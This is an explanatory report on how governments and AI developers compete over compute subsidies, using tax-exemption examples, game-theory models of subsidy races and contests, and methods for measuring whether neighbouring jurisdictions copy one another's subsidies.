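# Strategic competition over compute subsidies among AI developers and governments

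## Compute subsidies and who grants them

Compute is the industry's short name for the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. It is the largest cost of building these models, and governments and companies subsidise it in many ways to attract developers. A compute subsidy is any measure that lets a developer obtain compute for less than it would otherwise pay, such as a state waiving the sales tax on servers or a cloud company giving a start-up free hours on its machines. Anyone who offers a subsidy has reason to watch what rivals offer and respond to changes, because a data centre built in Virginia could have been built in Ohio, and a start-up that signs with one cloud company could have signed with another.

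### Why the price of compute matters

Growth in compute has driven much of the progress in AI so far, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. Compute also accounts for most of a developer's spending. Epoch AI found that it made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 57% of MiniMax's over the first three quarters of that year and 62% of Z.ai's over the first half. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese firms, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares, but the Anthropic figures rest on press reports and are less reliable.

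According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A 5% discount would save OpenAI $2.5 billion that year.

Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In Epoch AI's model, the whole facility costs about $8.5 billion a year, but this rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The model puts sales tax at zero because most American states exempt data-centre equipment, so the normal price of American compute already includes one subsidy.

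### The instruments

| Instrument | Who pays | What it mainly changes | How fast a rival can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales-tax relief | State, and often local, government | Where firms build | One legislative session |
| Property-tax relief | Counties, cities, school districts | Where firms build | Months |
| Faster tax write-offs | National treasury | How much firms build | One tax bill |
| Grants for chip plants | National government | Where chips are made; later, how many | A law in months, a plant in years |
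| Public computing centres | National or regional government | Who may use compute | Years |
| Compute vouchers | Government | Who may use compute | Months |
| Cheap power | The utility, its other customers or taxpayers | Where firms build | Months with spare power, years without |
| Cloud credits | Cloud company | Who may use compute, and on whose machines | Days or weeks |
| Supplier finance | Chip maker or cloud company | How much a favoured customer can buy | Weeks or months, for a rival with cash |

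The entries on speed are rough judgements, and the effects overlap. For example, a sales-tax exemption mostly moves a project from one state to another, but once nearly every state has one, it lowers the cost of building anywhere in the country.

To qualify for Virginia's sales tax exemption, a data center operator generally has to promise at least $150 million of investment and 50 jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). Once the operator signs a memorandum of understanding with the state, it and its tenants pay no sales tax on servers, routers, chillers and backup generators. The state's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) lists what qualifies. In most states the exemption certificate also waives the local share of the tax, according to *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a study by LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) for Good Jobs First, a watchdog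 group on business incentives. Counties in those states can therefore lose revenue because of a state decision.

States can easily copy one another's exemptions. Virginia introduced its exemption after it began losing projects to North Carolina and other states in the late 2000s, and other states then copied Virginia. Walczak (2026) recounts this history in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes.

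This kind of relief goes to whoever buys the servers, who is often not an AI developer. The best-resourced frontier developers, companies that train some of the most capable models of their time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer that rents servers benefits only to the extent that the owner lowers its prices.

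A faster write-off lets a firm deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit sooner. Firms normally deduct the cost of a server over several years, but American law now lets them deduct all of it in the first year if they bought the equipment after January 19, 2025. Hudak explains in *Are Taxpayers Helping to Finance America's Data Center Boom?* that the rule covers chips and servers but not the building, and that each replacement brings a new deduction. Because the rule is national, it makes projects more profitable in both Texas and Ohio without giving either state an advantage.

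With public computing centres and vouchers, by contrast, the government chooses the users. In *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) define public compute loosely as initiatives that use government funds to give particular groups access to compute. Examples include Europe's shared supercomputers and India's vouchers. Most such schemes serve researchers, not companies at the frontier. Vouchers are quicker to set up because recipients spend them with existing commercial providers, but Davies and Vipra warn that the money may therefore simply subsidise the incumbents.

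Electricity subsidies are the least transparent. Good Jobs First's *Shutting Down Data Center Subsidies* argues that large operators negotiate rates with utilities in private, and that household bills rise partly as a result. Private subsidies include cloud credits, which give customers free time on a cloud company's machines, and supplier finance, in which a chip maker or cloud company lends to or invests in a customer that then buys from it.

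### Two instruments on one scale

Take $1 billion of servers. A 6% sales-tax exemption saves the buyer $60 million on the day of purchase.

The write-off takes a little more arithmetic. At a 21% tax rate the buyer's deductions are worth $210 million in total, whether it takes them at once or over time, so the only gain from speed is that the money comes sooner. Spread over five equal yearly parts, with the first part now, the deductions save $42 million a year. With 8% discounting (a dollar next year counts as 1/1.08 of a dollar today) those five savings are worth

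42 × (1 + 1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³ + 1/1.08⁴) ≈ $181 million.

Deducting everything at once is therefore worth about $29 million more, roughly half the value of the exemption. The five equal parts are a simplification, and the gain is somewhat smaller under the ordinary American schedule, which puts more of the deduction into the early years.

The comparison also depends on whether the buyer is profitable. Sales tax is deductible, so a profitable firm that avoids $60 million of it gains about $47 million after federal tax. A firm without taxable profit gains nothing immediately from a bigger deduction. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai all spent more than they earned in the periods Epoch AI studied, so the write-off helps them mainly through the richer companies that own the data centres they rent.

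The exemption applies again each time the owner replaces the servers. Walczak estimates that this happens within three years at a cutting-edge data centre, while LeRoy and Tarczynska give a range of two to five years. Texas exempts its largest projects for 20 years. Over that period, an owner that spent $1 billion on servers every four years would buy them five times and save $300 million, worth about $178 million today at a discount rate of 8%. The write-off also applies to each new purchase as long as the law stands.

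The $60 million is close to an earlier estimate that Walczak made for the Tax Foundation and cites here. In that estimate, a data centre with $1 billion of investment and $33 million of yearly profit would, without an exemption, pay $58.3 million of sales tax in the first year and an average of $9.7 million a year after that. The tax would be much larger for current AI projects. Epoch AI's cost model implies roughly $21 billion of servers in a one-gigawatt facility, and a 6% sales tax on them would be nearly $1.3 billion.

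### Is a tax exemption a subsidy?

Walczak argues that exempting data centres from sales tax is not a subsidy. Like most public-finance economists, he thinks a sales tax should fall once, on final consumption. If a state also taxes servers, the cloud company passes the cost to the grocer that rents its software, and the grocer passes it to shoppers. Where groceries are taxed, shoppers then pay tax on top of tax, which economists call pyramiding. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 avoid this for factories by automatically exempting manufacturing machinery, without requiring promises of jobs or investment. Only New York and West Virginia do the same for all data centres. In other states, operators must meet conditions to get full relief or cannot get it at all. Texas's exemption for manufacturers amounts to $11.5 billion a year and, Walczak notes, faces no opposition. On this view, data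 centres get the same kind of exemption as manufacturers but must do more paperwork to receive it. Americans for Tax Reform, another anti-tax group, adds that by the critics' logic every exemption for a production input would be a subsidy.

The critics treat paying sales tax as the norm. LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that a data-centre company is the end user of its servers, and that end users pay sales tax unless a state exempts them. They also point out that a state forgoes revenue by agreement, in return for a company's promise to invest or hire, which is how the accounting standard for American state and local governments defines a tax abatement. Virginia's own accounting is consistent with this view. JoJack (2025) reports in *JLARC* that the legislature's auditor counts the data-centre exemption as 53% of the state's spending on incentives. By contrast, the state left out manufacturers'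 machinery when it studied its sales-tax exemptions as tax expenditures.

The form of the deal is weak evidence, though, because Walczak's complaint is that lawmakers picked the wrong form. Whether a data centre resembles a factory matters more. If it does, he has a strong case. But Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*, which defends the relief, acknowledges that service firms and wholesalers historically did not get such robust exemptions, and a company that sells storage and processing looks at least as much like a service firm as like a steel mill. Some of the critics' other points concern whether the exemption is wasteful, which is a separate question from whether it is a subsidy. For example, LeRoy (2026), in *Testimony of Greg LeRoy*, told Maryland's legislators that the internet giants do not need the money.

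Trade law defines a subsidy but does not settle whether a tax exemption for data centres is one. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a subsidy exists where a government forgoes revenue "otherwise due" and thereby confers a benefit. Other members can act against it only if it is specific to certain enterprises or industries. An exemption for data centres alone looks specific. Whether the revenue was otherwise due depends on whether the baseline is the general rule that buyers pay the tax or the relief that comparable buyers receive.

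For competition between states, whether a sales tax exemption is called a subsidy matters less than the price companies pay. A company pays no sales tax on servers in Virginia and at least 7.25% in California, and Walczak himself argues that such gaps move investment. The exemption is therefore a compute subsidy in the broad sense, even if it is also good tax policy. Oddly, Oregon offers the same saving without subsidising anybody because it has no sales tax, while a neighbour that wants to match Oregon has to grant an exemption, which counts as a subsidy.

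### Games, best replies and equilibrium

Economists treat this kind of rivalry as a game, a situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the best result when the others' choices are fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

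Suppose a company will put one data centre, with $1 billion of servers, in either of two identical states, East and West. Hosting it brings a state $80 million in property tax, wages and the like, plus $60 million of sales tax if the state charges it. The company goes where the tax is lower and tosses a coin if there is no difference. The average results, in millions of dollars with East's first, are:

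| | West taxes | West exempts |
|---|---|---|
| **East taxes** | 70, 70 | 0, 80 |
| **East exempts** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

If both tax, each has an even chance of $140 million, for an expected value of $70 million. East does better to exempt whether West taxes ($80 million rather than $70 million) or exempts ($40 million rather than nothing). West faces the same payoffs, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to exempt, which leaves each with $40 million. Both would be better off if both kept the tax, but neither can bring that about alone.

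In this version a state exempts regardless of what its neighbour does, so it is not responding to the neighbour. That changes if the benefit of hosting falls from $80 million to $50 million. If the neighbour taxes, a state now gets $55 million on average by taxing and $50 million by exempting. If the neighbour exempts, it gets nothing by taxing and $25 million by exempting. Both states taxing and both states exempting are then equilibria, and a state exempts only because the other does.

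### The argument in four steps

An argument about the dangers of AI can start from this kind of rivalry, with each step depending on the one before it.

1. Governments and firms match one another's compute subsidies: when one makes compute cheaper, its rivals follow.
2. Once they have matched, nobody has gained an edge, but compute has become cheaper for every developer.
3. Cheaper compute speeds up the capabilities of AI models more than it speeds up safety, the work of reducing the chance that an AI system causes serious harm.
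4. The risk of serious harm therefore rises.

In the two-state example, the company pays $60 million less for its servers than it would have if both states had kept the tax, whichever state wins the coin toss. The game does not model what the company does with the savings.

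## Strategic complements and substitutes in subsidy competition

In the two-state example, a state gained more from exempting when its neighbour also exempted. In the first version, the gain rose from $10 million to $40 million. Exemptions in that example are strategic complements, meaning that when one player does more, the other gains more from doing more too. Choices are strategic substitutes when one player doing more reduces the other's gain from doing more.

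Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer drew this distinction for competing firms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985). They asked whether one firm's aggressive play (a lower price or a larger output) raises or lowers the extra profit its rival would earn by being slightly more aggressive too. The first step of the argument about AI risk depends on the answer to the same question. If compute subsidies are substitutes, a government that sees a rival subsidise more has reason to subsidise less.

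### Harm and incentive

A rival's subsidy can hurt a government without giving it a reason to raise its own. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguish spillovers, which are the effects of one player's choice on another's payoff, from complementarity, which concerns the effect on the other's best choice. A state that loses a data centre to its neighbour's exemption suffers a negative spillover. It should offer more only if an extra dollar of subsidy now buys it more than before, and the dollar may well buy less if the neighbour's offer is too high to match.

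Let U(s, r) be a government's payoff when it grants a subsidy s and its rival grants r. The rival's subsidy does harm if U falls as r rises. A reaction function gives the best s for each r, and its slope is

slope = (∂²U/∂s∂r) / (−∂²U/∂s²).

The denominator is positive at a best reply, so the numerator determines the slope's sign. The numerator measures how the rival's subsidy changes the return on one more dollar of one's own. Subsidies are strategic complements if the slope is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative.

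Governments usually have several instruments. In that case, *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) requires, in addition to the condition about rivals, that raising one of a player's instruments never make raising another less worthwhile. A state with a tight budget could easily violate this condition, since providing cheap power for data centres leaves less money for tax relief.

Spillovers from subsidies can also be positive. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices that chip designers paid to factories between 2004 and 2019 to estimate how costs fall with experience. In its broadest estimate, a wafer (the silicon disc that factories cut into chips) made in another country added about 5% as much to a producer's know-how as a wafer of its own. A foreign subsidy that expands production would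 lower prices for buyers abroad and, by this estimate, slightly increase competitors' know-how. These results are preliminary and don't account for national security.

TheEFFECT of a shock depends on the steepness of the slope as well as its sign. Suppose an outside event leads each of two governments to want to add $1 billion of subsidy, whatever the other does. With a slope of one half, each adds another 50 cents for every dollar its rival adds, and each subsidy ends up $2 billion higher. In general, the initial increase is multiplied by 1/(1 − slope), so a slope of minus one quarter shrinks it to $0.8 billion. Cooper and John also prove that, when players are alike and choices vary smoothly, there can be several symmetric equilibria only if the slope is at least one somewhere. For such governments, a subsidy race can therefore settle at either a high or a low level, depending on what each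 side expects, only if they would at some point match each other's increases at least dollar for dollar.

### Two exporters and a third market

The best-known model of subsidy rivalry between countries comes from the economists Barbara Spencer and James Brander. In their *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, governments use subsidies to capture a larger share of industries that earn unusually high profits. Governments set their subsidies first, and firms respond. In the simple version they published in 1985, two countries each have one firm, and both firms sell everything they make in a third country. The firms could be two cloud companies that rent compute to foreign developers.

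Suppose buyers will pay $60 more than the cost of production for the first unit, and $1 less for each further unit. The home firm produces q and receives a subsidy of s per unit, while the foreign firm produces f and receives r. The home firm's profit is

(60 + s − q − f) × q.

The home firm's best output is (60 + s − f)/2, where s is its subsidy per unit and f is the foreign firm's output. The foreign firm's best output has the same form, and solving the two equations gives a home output of q = (60 + 2s − r)/3, where r is the foreign subsidy per unit. A home subsidy of $3 per unit thus raises the home firm's output by two units and lowers the foreign firm's by one. The home government subsidises to bring about that foreign cut. Without a subsidy, the home firm could announce a larger output, but the foreign firm would not believe it, because producing that much would reduce the home firm's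 profit.

The subsidy itself moves money from the country's taxpayers to its firm, so the country's net gain is its output times the margin between price and cost:

(60 + 2s − r)/3 × (60 − s − r)/3.

A government's payoff is highest when its subsidy is s = (60 − r)/4, where r is the rival government's subsidy. The best subsidy is 15 if the rival grants nothing and 12 if the rival grants 12. Each extra unit of rival subsidy lowers the best subsidy by a quarter of a unit, so the subsidies are strategic substitutes.

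With no subsidies, each firm sells 20 units at a margin of $20, so each country gains $400. If only the home country subsidises, at $15 a unit, it gains $450 and the foreign country's gain drops to $225. In equilibrium, both countries grant $12 a unit and each gains $288. The table shows the gains if each country can grant either $12 a unit or nothing, with the home country's gain first.

| | Foreign grants nothing | Foreign grants 12 |
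|---|---|---|
| **Home grants nothing** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Home grants 12** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

The foreign subsidy costs the home country 144 if it does not respond. It also weakens the home country's reason to subsidise, since granting 12 now adds 32 instead of 48. Both countries subsidise anyway, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Spencer and Brander likewise conclude that the equilibrium is jointly bad for the subsidising countries. Subsidies can therefore leave both countries worse off without being strategic complements. An observer who saw both countries granting 12 could easily mistake this for matching, and the statistical work on neighbour effects is meant to distinguish the two.

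The model also weakens the link between the first two steps of the argument about AI risk. In equilibrium, the margin falls from $20 to $12 and sales rise from 40 units to 48. Buyers get cheaper compute even though each government would have subsidised more if the other had subsidised less.

Buyers gain more than the two exporting countries lose. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by 352, from 800 to 1,152, while the two countries lose a total of 224. The world as a whole gains because two firms with so little competition produce too little, and the subsidies lead them to produce more. Goldberg and colleagues note that trade economists have been fairly relaxed about industrial subsidies for this reason, while economists in general worry about retaliation and a race to the bottom. A country whose own developers buy much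 of the compute would keep part of the buyers' gain.

Whether a government should subsidise its firms depends on how they compete. In *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, Eaton and Grossman found that a subsidy is often the right policy when firms choose quantities, but that a tax is generally right when they compete on price. Suppose a home firm and a foreign firm sell slightly different services and have no production costs. Each sells 60 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Without a subsidy or tax, both charge $20 and earn $800. If the home government pays its firm a subsidy of $3 per unit, the home firm's price falls to $18.40 and the foreign firm's to $19.60. The home country's gain, after subtracting the subsidy, falls to about $788. A tax of $3 per unit instead raises the home firm's price to $21.60 and the foreign firm's to $20.40, and the home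 country's gain, including the tax revenue, rises to about $804. The tax helps because it commits the home firm to a higher price, which leads the foreign firm to raise its own.

Compute probably fits the quantity version better, because chip plants and data centres take far longer to build than prices take to change. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, showed that, under mild assumptions about demand, firms that fix their production first and then compete on price reach the same outcome as firms that compete on quantity. The quantity version fits less well for a cloud company that has idle machines or whose customers cannot easily switch to another service. Bulow and colleagues also warn against inferring the slope from the type of competition, because quantity competition can produce complements if demand has constant elasticity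 (a 1% rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage). The figure of minus one quarter above assumes linear demand.

In *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries*, Dixit and Grossman asked whether the case for a subsidy survives when several oligopolistic industries draw on the same scarce input. For example, if a country has limited spare electricity, a subsidy that helps cloud companies expand raises the price of power for its other exporters. The cloud companies' added profit then comes partly at the expense of those exporters, a cost that a single-industry model leaves out.

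### Two regions and one plant

Only one region can win a given data centre, so bidding for it differs from sharing a market. Suppose region A values the data centre at $100 million and region B values it at $80 million, counting tax revenue, wages and any other benefits officials care about. A's site is also $10 million cheaper for the company. B will bid up to $80 million, so A must offer $70 million, or a dollar more if the company would choose B in a tie. A wins and keeps $30 million of the value.

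Up to a limit, each extra dollar that B is willing to bid raises A's offer by a dollar, so the subsidies are strategic complements. This slope of one is far steeper than any in the export model. A reaches its limit of $100 million when B is willing to bid $110 million. If B is willing to bid more, A drops out and offers nothing.

The $70 million does not change where the plant goes. Without subsidies, the company would have chosen A for its cheaper site, so the whole sum is a gift from A's taxpayers to the company. Bidding can do some good if the cheaper site is in B. Without bidding, the company would then choose B, where the plant is worth $80 million to B and saves the company $10 million, for a total of $90 million. With bidding, A wins by offering $90 million, and the plant is worth $100 million there. Defenders of bidding rely on cases like this, in which bids reveal who would benefit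 most.

That defence depends on officials bidding what the plant is worth to residents. If B's governor wants an announcement before an election and will pay $95 million for it, A has to offer $85 million, so B's politics raise the cost to A's residents. The company also gains if A overestimates B's limit, so it has little reason to correct the mistake. Its gain is largest when the regions are alike. If two regions have equally good sites and both value the plant at $80 million, both will bid that much, and the winner will gain nothing overall.

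Most American sales-tax exemptions are open to any operator that qualifies, which makes matching more expensive. Suppose A also expects three similar plants that would come without any subsidy. If it can match B only through a general exemption worth $70 million per plant, it gives up $280 million to win something worth $100 million, so it would offer at most $25 million per plant. A state that would have a lot of investment without subsidies therefore has less reason to match than a state that would have none, unless it can limit the relief to projects that might otherwise go elsewhere.

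### A contest for one prize

Some rivalry in AI resembles a race more than a market, because much of the reward may go to whoever has the best model. Economists call this a contest, a competition in which each player's chance of a prize rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals' efforts. Take two developers and a prize worth $100 billion. Compute comes in units that cost $1 billion each, and a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute used. A developer that buys x units against a rival's y expects a profit, in billions of dollars, of

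100 × x/(x + y) − x.

If a rival buys y units, the developer's best reply is to buy x = 10√y − y units. The best reply is 21 units when the rival buys 9, 25 when the rival buys 25, and 21 again when the rival buys 49. If the rival buys 100 units or more, the developer does best to buy nothing.

A developer's reaction function rises and then falls. When the developer is well ahead, extra compute from its rival makes the race closer. An extra unit of compute is more likely to decide a close race, so the developer adds compute too. When the developer is behind, extra compute from its rival makes the race less close, and the developer cuts back. Compute is therefore a strategic complement for the favourite, the player more likely to win, and a strategic substitute for the underdog.

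Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, shows that this pattern extends beyond the formula used here to a large family of two-player contests in which effort and luck together determine performance. The pattern may not hold if the contestants use different technologies. For example, if one developer takes an approach to research with a wider spread of results, the favourite may no longer treat effort as a complement.

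If a government pays half the cost of one developer's compute, that developer raises its purchases from 25 units to 44.4, and its rival cuts its own from 25 to 22.2. The subsidised developer's chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds. Its expected profit rises from $25 billion to $44.4 billion, while the rival's falls from $25 billion to $11.1 billion.

If a second government then also halves the rival's costs, both developers buy 50 units. The favourite buys more because its rival's costs are now equally low. This fits Kirkegaard's general finding that better incentives for the underdog make both players work harder. Total compute rises to 100 units, compared with 66.7 under one subsidy and 50 under none, and each developer again has an even chance of winning. Developers and taxpayers together now spend $100 billion on the compute, which equals the full value of the prize.

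But a government that counted only the prize and the full cost of the compute would not offer the first subsidy. With the subsidy, its country would expect to win $66.7 billion and spend $44.4 billion on compute, for a net gain of $22.2 billion, compared with $25 billion without any subsidies. Matching the subsidy would be even worse for the second government, which would gain nothing net, compared with $11.1 billion if it held back.

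Governments may value a win more than their developers do, for military reasons among others. In this example, a government gains by halving its developer's costs against an unsubsidised rival if it values a win at more than about $117 billion. If the rival already has the same subsidy, the threshold rises to about $167 billion. A government that values a win at between these amounts would subsidise only if its rival did not. For a government to subsidise because its rival did, the rival's subsidy would have to alarm it enough to raise the value it places on winning from below $117 billion to above $167 billion. If both governments place a high but fixed value on winning, both subsidise, but neither does so in response to the other.

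### Committing before the rival moves

Rivals can also learn what a developer is going to do from a long-term subsidy or a signed chip contract. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, studied when a player gains by committing to a level of effort before the others choose theirs. He found that the favourite commits to more effort than it would otherwise make and the underdog to less.

If the first mover buys x units, a rival that pays full price buys 10√x − x, so total compute is 10√x and the first mover wins with probability √x/10. If the first mover also pays full price, its expected profit is 10√x − x, which peaks at 25 units. It would have bought 25 anyway, so moving first gains it nothing. If it pays half price, its expected profit is 10√x − x/2, which peaks at 100 units, exactly enough that the rival buys none. The table shows the results when the favourite pays half price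 and the underdog full price, with profits in billions of dollars.

| Who commits first | Favourite's units | Underdog's units | Favourite's profit | Underdog's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44.4 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Favourite | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Underdog | 37.5 | 12.5 | 56.3 | 12.5 |

The underdog gains by committing to a modest effort because the favourite then reduces its own. Both developers do best when the underdog moves first, so if they can choose when to commit, the favourite has reason to wait. The case in which it buys 100 units may then never arise. That case matters more if something forces the favourite to move early, such as a long queue for chips.

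*Commitment in Symmetric Contests* (Possajennikov, 2008) proves that neither of two equal players can gain by committing to any level of effort, as long as extra effort does not have increasing returns in the formula for winning. If the increasing returns are strong enough that a small lead in compute greatly raises the chance of winning, one of the players can gain by committing.

The result also changes with more than two players. Three equal developers would buy 22.2 units each and expect $11.1 billion of profit. If one of them can commit first, it buys 37.5, the others cut back to 18.75 each, and its profit rises to $12.5 billion. Each developer in a three-way race is behind the other two combined, so each cuts back when its rivals' effort rises, as an underdog would. Dixit shows that with many players, any of them gains by overcommitting as long as none is more likely than not to win.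 The frontier has at least five well-resourced developers, so the AI industry is probably closer to this case than to the two-player one.

People in a laboratory behave partly as the theory predicts. In Shogren and Baik's *Favorites and Underdogs* (1992), favourites who moved first committed more effort than in the equilibrium without commitment, and underdogs often chose the best reply. The players' combined effort also used up significantly more of the prize's value when one of them could commit first. Governments and AI companies have far more at stake and more time to think, so the experiment offers only modest support for applying the theory to them.

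### Which way compute subsidies lean

Mobile investment is the strongest reason to expect competitors to match each other's subsidies. When a company could build the same data centre in either of two states, the states' offers are strategic complements, as are the offers of two cloud companies competing for one start-up. The effect is weaker where much of the investment would stay anyway or where subsidies must go to every company. Chip plants are harder to classify. The bidding model applies when two countries compete for the same manufacturer, but the export model fits better, and suggests substitutes, if each country supports its own producer and both producers sell in the same market.

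Winner-take-all prizes lead rivals to match each other's subsidies less consistently than talk of an AI race implies. The contest model predicts the most matching from a leader whose challenger is catching up, and the least from a country with little hope of winning, which has reason to save its money.

Concern about relative position leads a government to match its rival's subsidies only if each additional dollar of lag does more harm than the last. If every dollar does equal harm, the rival's subsidy leaves the government worse off but doesn't change the return on its own next dollar, so the slope of its response is zero. Suppose instead that the harm grows with the square of the gap, the cost of the subsidy grows with the square of its size, and the harm is weighted three times as heavily as the cost. The government then grants three quarters of whatever its rival grants. If both governments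 respond this way, the multiplier is four, and an event that initially made each want to add $1 billion would end with each adding $4 billion. Security fears could well grow faster as the gap widens, since officials may tolerate a small lag in military technology and panic at a large one.

Budget limits make governments less able to match rivals' subsidies. Each extra dollar is harder to find, which flattens the reaction function, and eventually a bidder has to drop out. Most American states have to balance their budgets, but tax exemptions loosen this constraint in practice because they need no appropriation and much of their cost falls on later legislatures.

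In these models, matching is most likely among American states competing for movable data centres. The prediction for national governments is much less clear, because it depends on how far security fears outweigh the tendency to hold back in the export and contest models.

If subsidies are complements, restraint should spread in the same way, because a cut by one government weakens the other's reason to spend. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, had pairs of people play repeated games in which both would gain by cooperating but neither had a short-term reason to. The pairs cooperated significantly more when their choices were complements than when they were substitutes, partly because some of them reached full cooperation faster. The states most prone to a subsidy race may therefore also find it easiest to agree to limit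 subsidies.

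## Neighbour effects and how they are measured

Theory alone cannot show whether governments match one another's compute subsidies, so researchers try to estimate neighbour effects from data. A neighbour effect is the causal effect that policies in nearby or comparable jurisdictions have on a jurisdiction's own policy. Neighbours need not share a border. Virginia may respond more to Texas than to Kentucky, which it borders, if companies are choosing between Virginia and Texas, and a national government may watch trade rivals on other continents.

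### Why one policy may lead to another

The most obvious cause of neighbour effects is competition for mobile investment, as in the two-state example. Brueckner (2003), in *Strategic Interaction Among Governments*, calls models of such competition resource-flow models and distinguishes them from spillover models, in which one jurisdiction's policy directly affects another.

A state can also learn from its neighbours. If the first exemption brings jobs at a tolerable cost, other states may copy it even if they have lost nothing to the first state. Voters can also judge their governor against the one next door, which economists call yardstick competition. The governor may then copy a popular subsidy even if no data centre would have moved without it. Nguyễn (2020), in *Empirical Studies on Public Expenditure Interaction Among Neighboring Jurisdictions*, lists yardstick competition, fiscal competition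 and spillovers as the main reasons local governments' spending decisions affect one another.

Lobbying is a less clear case. If a cloud company takes the same bill to ten states in the same month, the states may pass ten similar laws without influencing one another. This is a neighbour effect only if one state's law makes the next more likely to pass, for instance because the company's lobbyists can now threaten to build across the border.

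These causes affect a subsidy race differently. Competition for investment keeps states under pressure to offer subsidies for as long as their rivals do. Learning can discourage subsidies, since a state that sees its neighbour lose a lot of revenue for few jobs may decide against an exemption.

Governments that face the same shock can adopt similar policies without any neighbour effect. In *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) count at least 305 industrial policy measures that governments announced in response to the war in the Middle East during its first two months. Many of those governments would have acted even if no other government had. Similarly, if an AI boom led data-centre developers to approach every state government in the same year, many states could grant exemptions without any state copying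 another.

### The spatial equation

Most studies estimate some version of one equation:

sᵢ = ρ × (wᵢ₁s₁ + wᵢ₂s₂ + …) + βxᵢ + eᵢ.

Here sᵢ is jurisdiction i's own subsidy, and the brackets hold a weighted average of its neighbours' subsidies. The term xᵢ represents the jurisdiction's own characteristics, such as income or spare electricity, and β measures their effect. The error term eᵢ covers everything else. The coefficient ρ (rho) is the average slope of the reaction functions. Brueckner treats a nonzero estimate of ρ as confirmation that governments interact.

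The researcher chooses the weights. They can be equal for all states that share a border, fall with distance, or rise with trade or with similarity in industry and income. Suppose a state's three neighbours grant $0, $30 million and $60 million. With equal weights, the average is $30 million. If the state competes mainly with the most generous neighbour, the researcher might give that neighbour a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, which raises the average to $51 million. With ρ at 0.5, the neighbours' grants add $15 million to the state's own subsidy in the first case and $25.5 million in the second. For data centres, similar power prices may be a better guide than distance to which states compete with each other.

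Two hypothetical regions, East and West, respond only to each other, again with ρ at 0.5. A new governor in East wants to raise the subsidy by 1, whatever West does. West responds by adding 0.5, East then adds another 0.25, West adds 0.125, and so on. East ends up 1.33 higher and West 0.67 higher. If a common shock had pushed both regions to raise their subsidies by 1 at the same time, each would have ended up 2 higher. A common shock and a neighbour effect can therefore operate together, with the neighbour effect enlarging the impact of the shock.

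### Why correlation does not show a response

Suppose an observer sees both regions raise their subsidies by 2. Each may have received a push of 1 and responded to the other with ρ = 0.5, or may equally have received a push of 2 and ignored the other.

A simple comparison gives the wrong answer even when the pushes are unrelated. If East and West receive independent pushes of the same typical size and ρ is 0.5, a regression of East's subsidy on West's gives a slope of 0.8. The slope is too high because West's subsidy is partly a response to East's. The slope would also be 0.8 if ρ were zero and the pushes had a correlation of 0.8.

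Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, named this difficulty the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour reflects the behaviour of its members, so the fact that members resemble the average does not show that the average influences them. In his linear model, a person's behaviour depends on the group's average behaviour and on the person's own characteristics. Put in terms of subsidies, if every state in a region has the same amount of spare power, each state's subsidy equals that amount multiplied by

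β/(1 − ρ).

This ratio can be estimated from the data, but β and ρ cannot be estimated separately. A ratio of 2, for example, fits both β = 1 with ρ = 0.5 and β = 2 with ρ = 0. The method also fails in the opposite case, where all regions have the same average amount of spare power. Their average subsidies then do not differ either, so there is no variation for a state to respond to. Manski concludes that the method can work only if the characteristics that define the groups and those that affect behaviour are moderately related, so that regions differ from one another and states also differ within each region.

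These results hold even if the members of a group share no unobserved influence, though governments facing the same AI boom probably do share some. Manski also shows that researchers who don't already know which group each member compares itself with cannot infer it from behaviour, so trying several sets of weights and keeping the one that fits best does not solve the problem. A state may also respond more to its neighbour's circumstances than to its neighbour's policy. For example, Ohio might offer an exemption because Virginia has better fibre connections, whether or not Virginia has an exemption too.

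### What would show one

One solution is to use an instrument, an event that changes the neighbour's subsidy and can affect one's own only through that change. For example, the arrival of East's new governor raises East's subsidy by 1.33 and West's by 0.67, and dividing West's increase by East's gives 0.5, the true ρ. The method fails if the event also affects West directly. A new power line might lead East to court data centres, but if it also lowered power prices in West, West might court them because of the cheaper power rather than East's subsidy.

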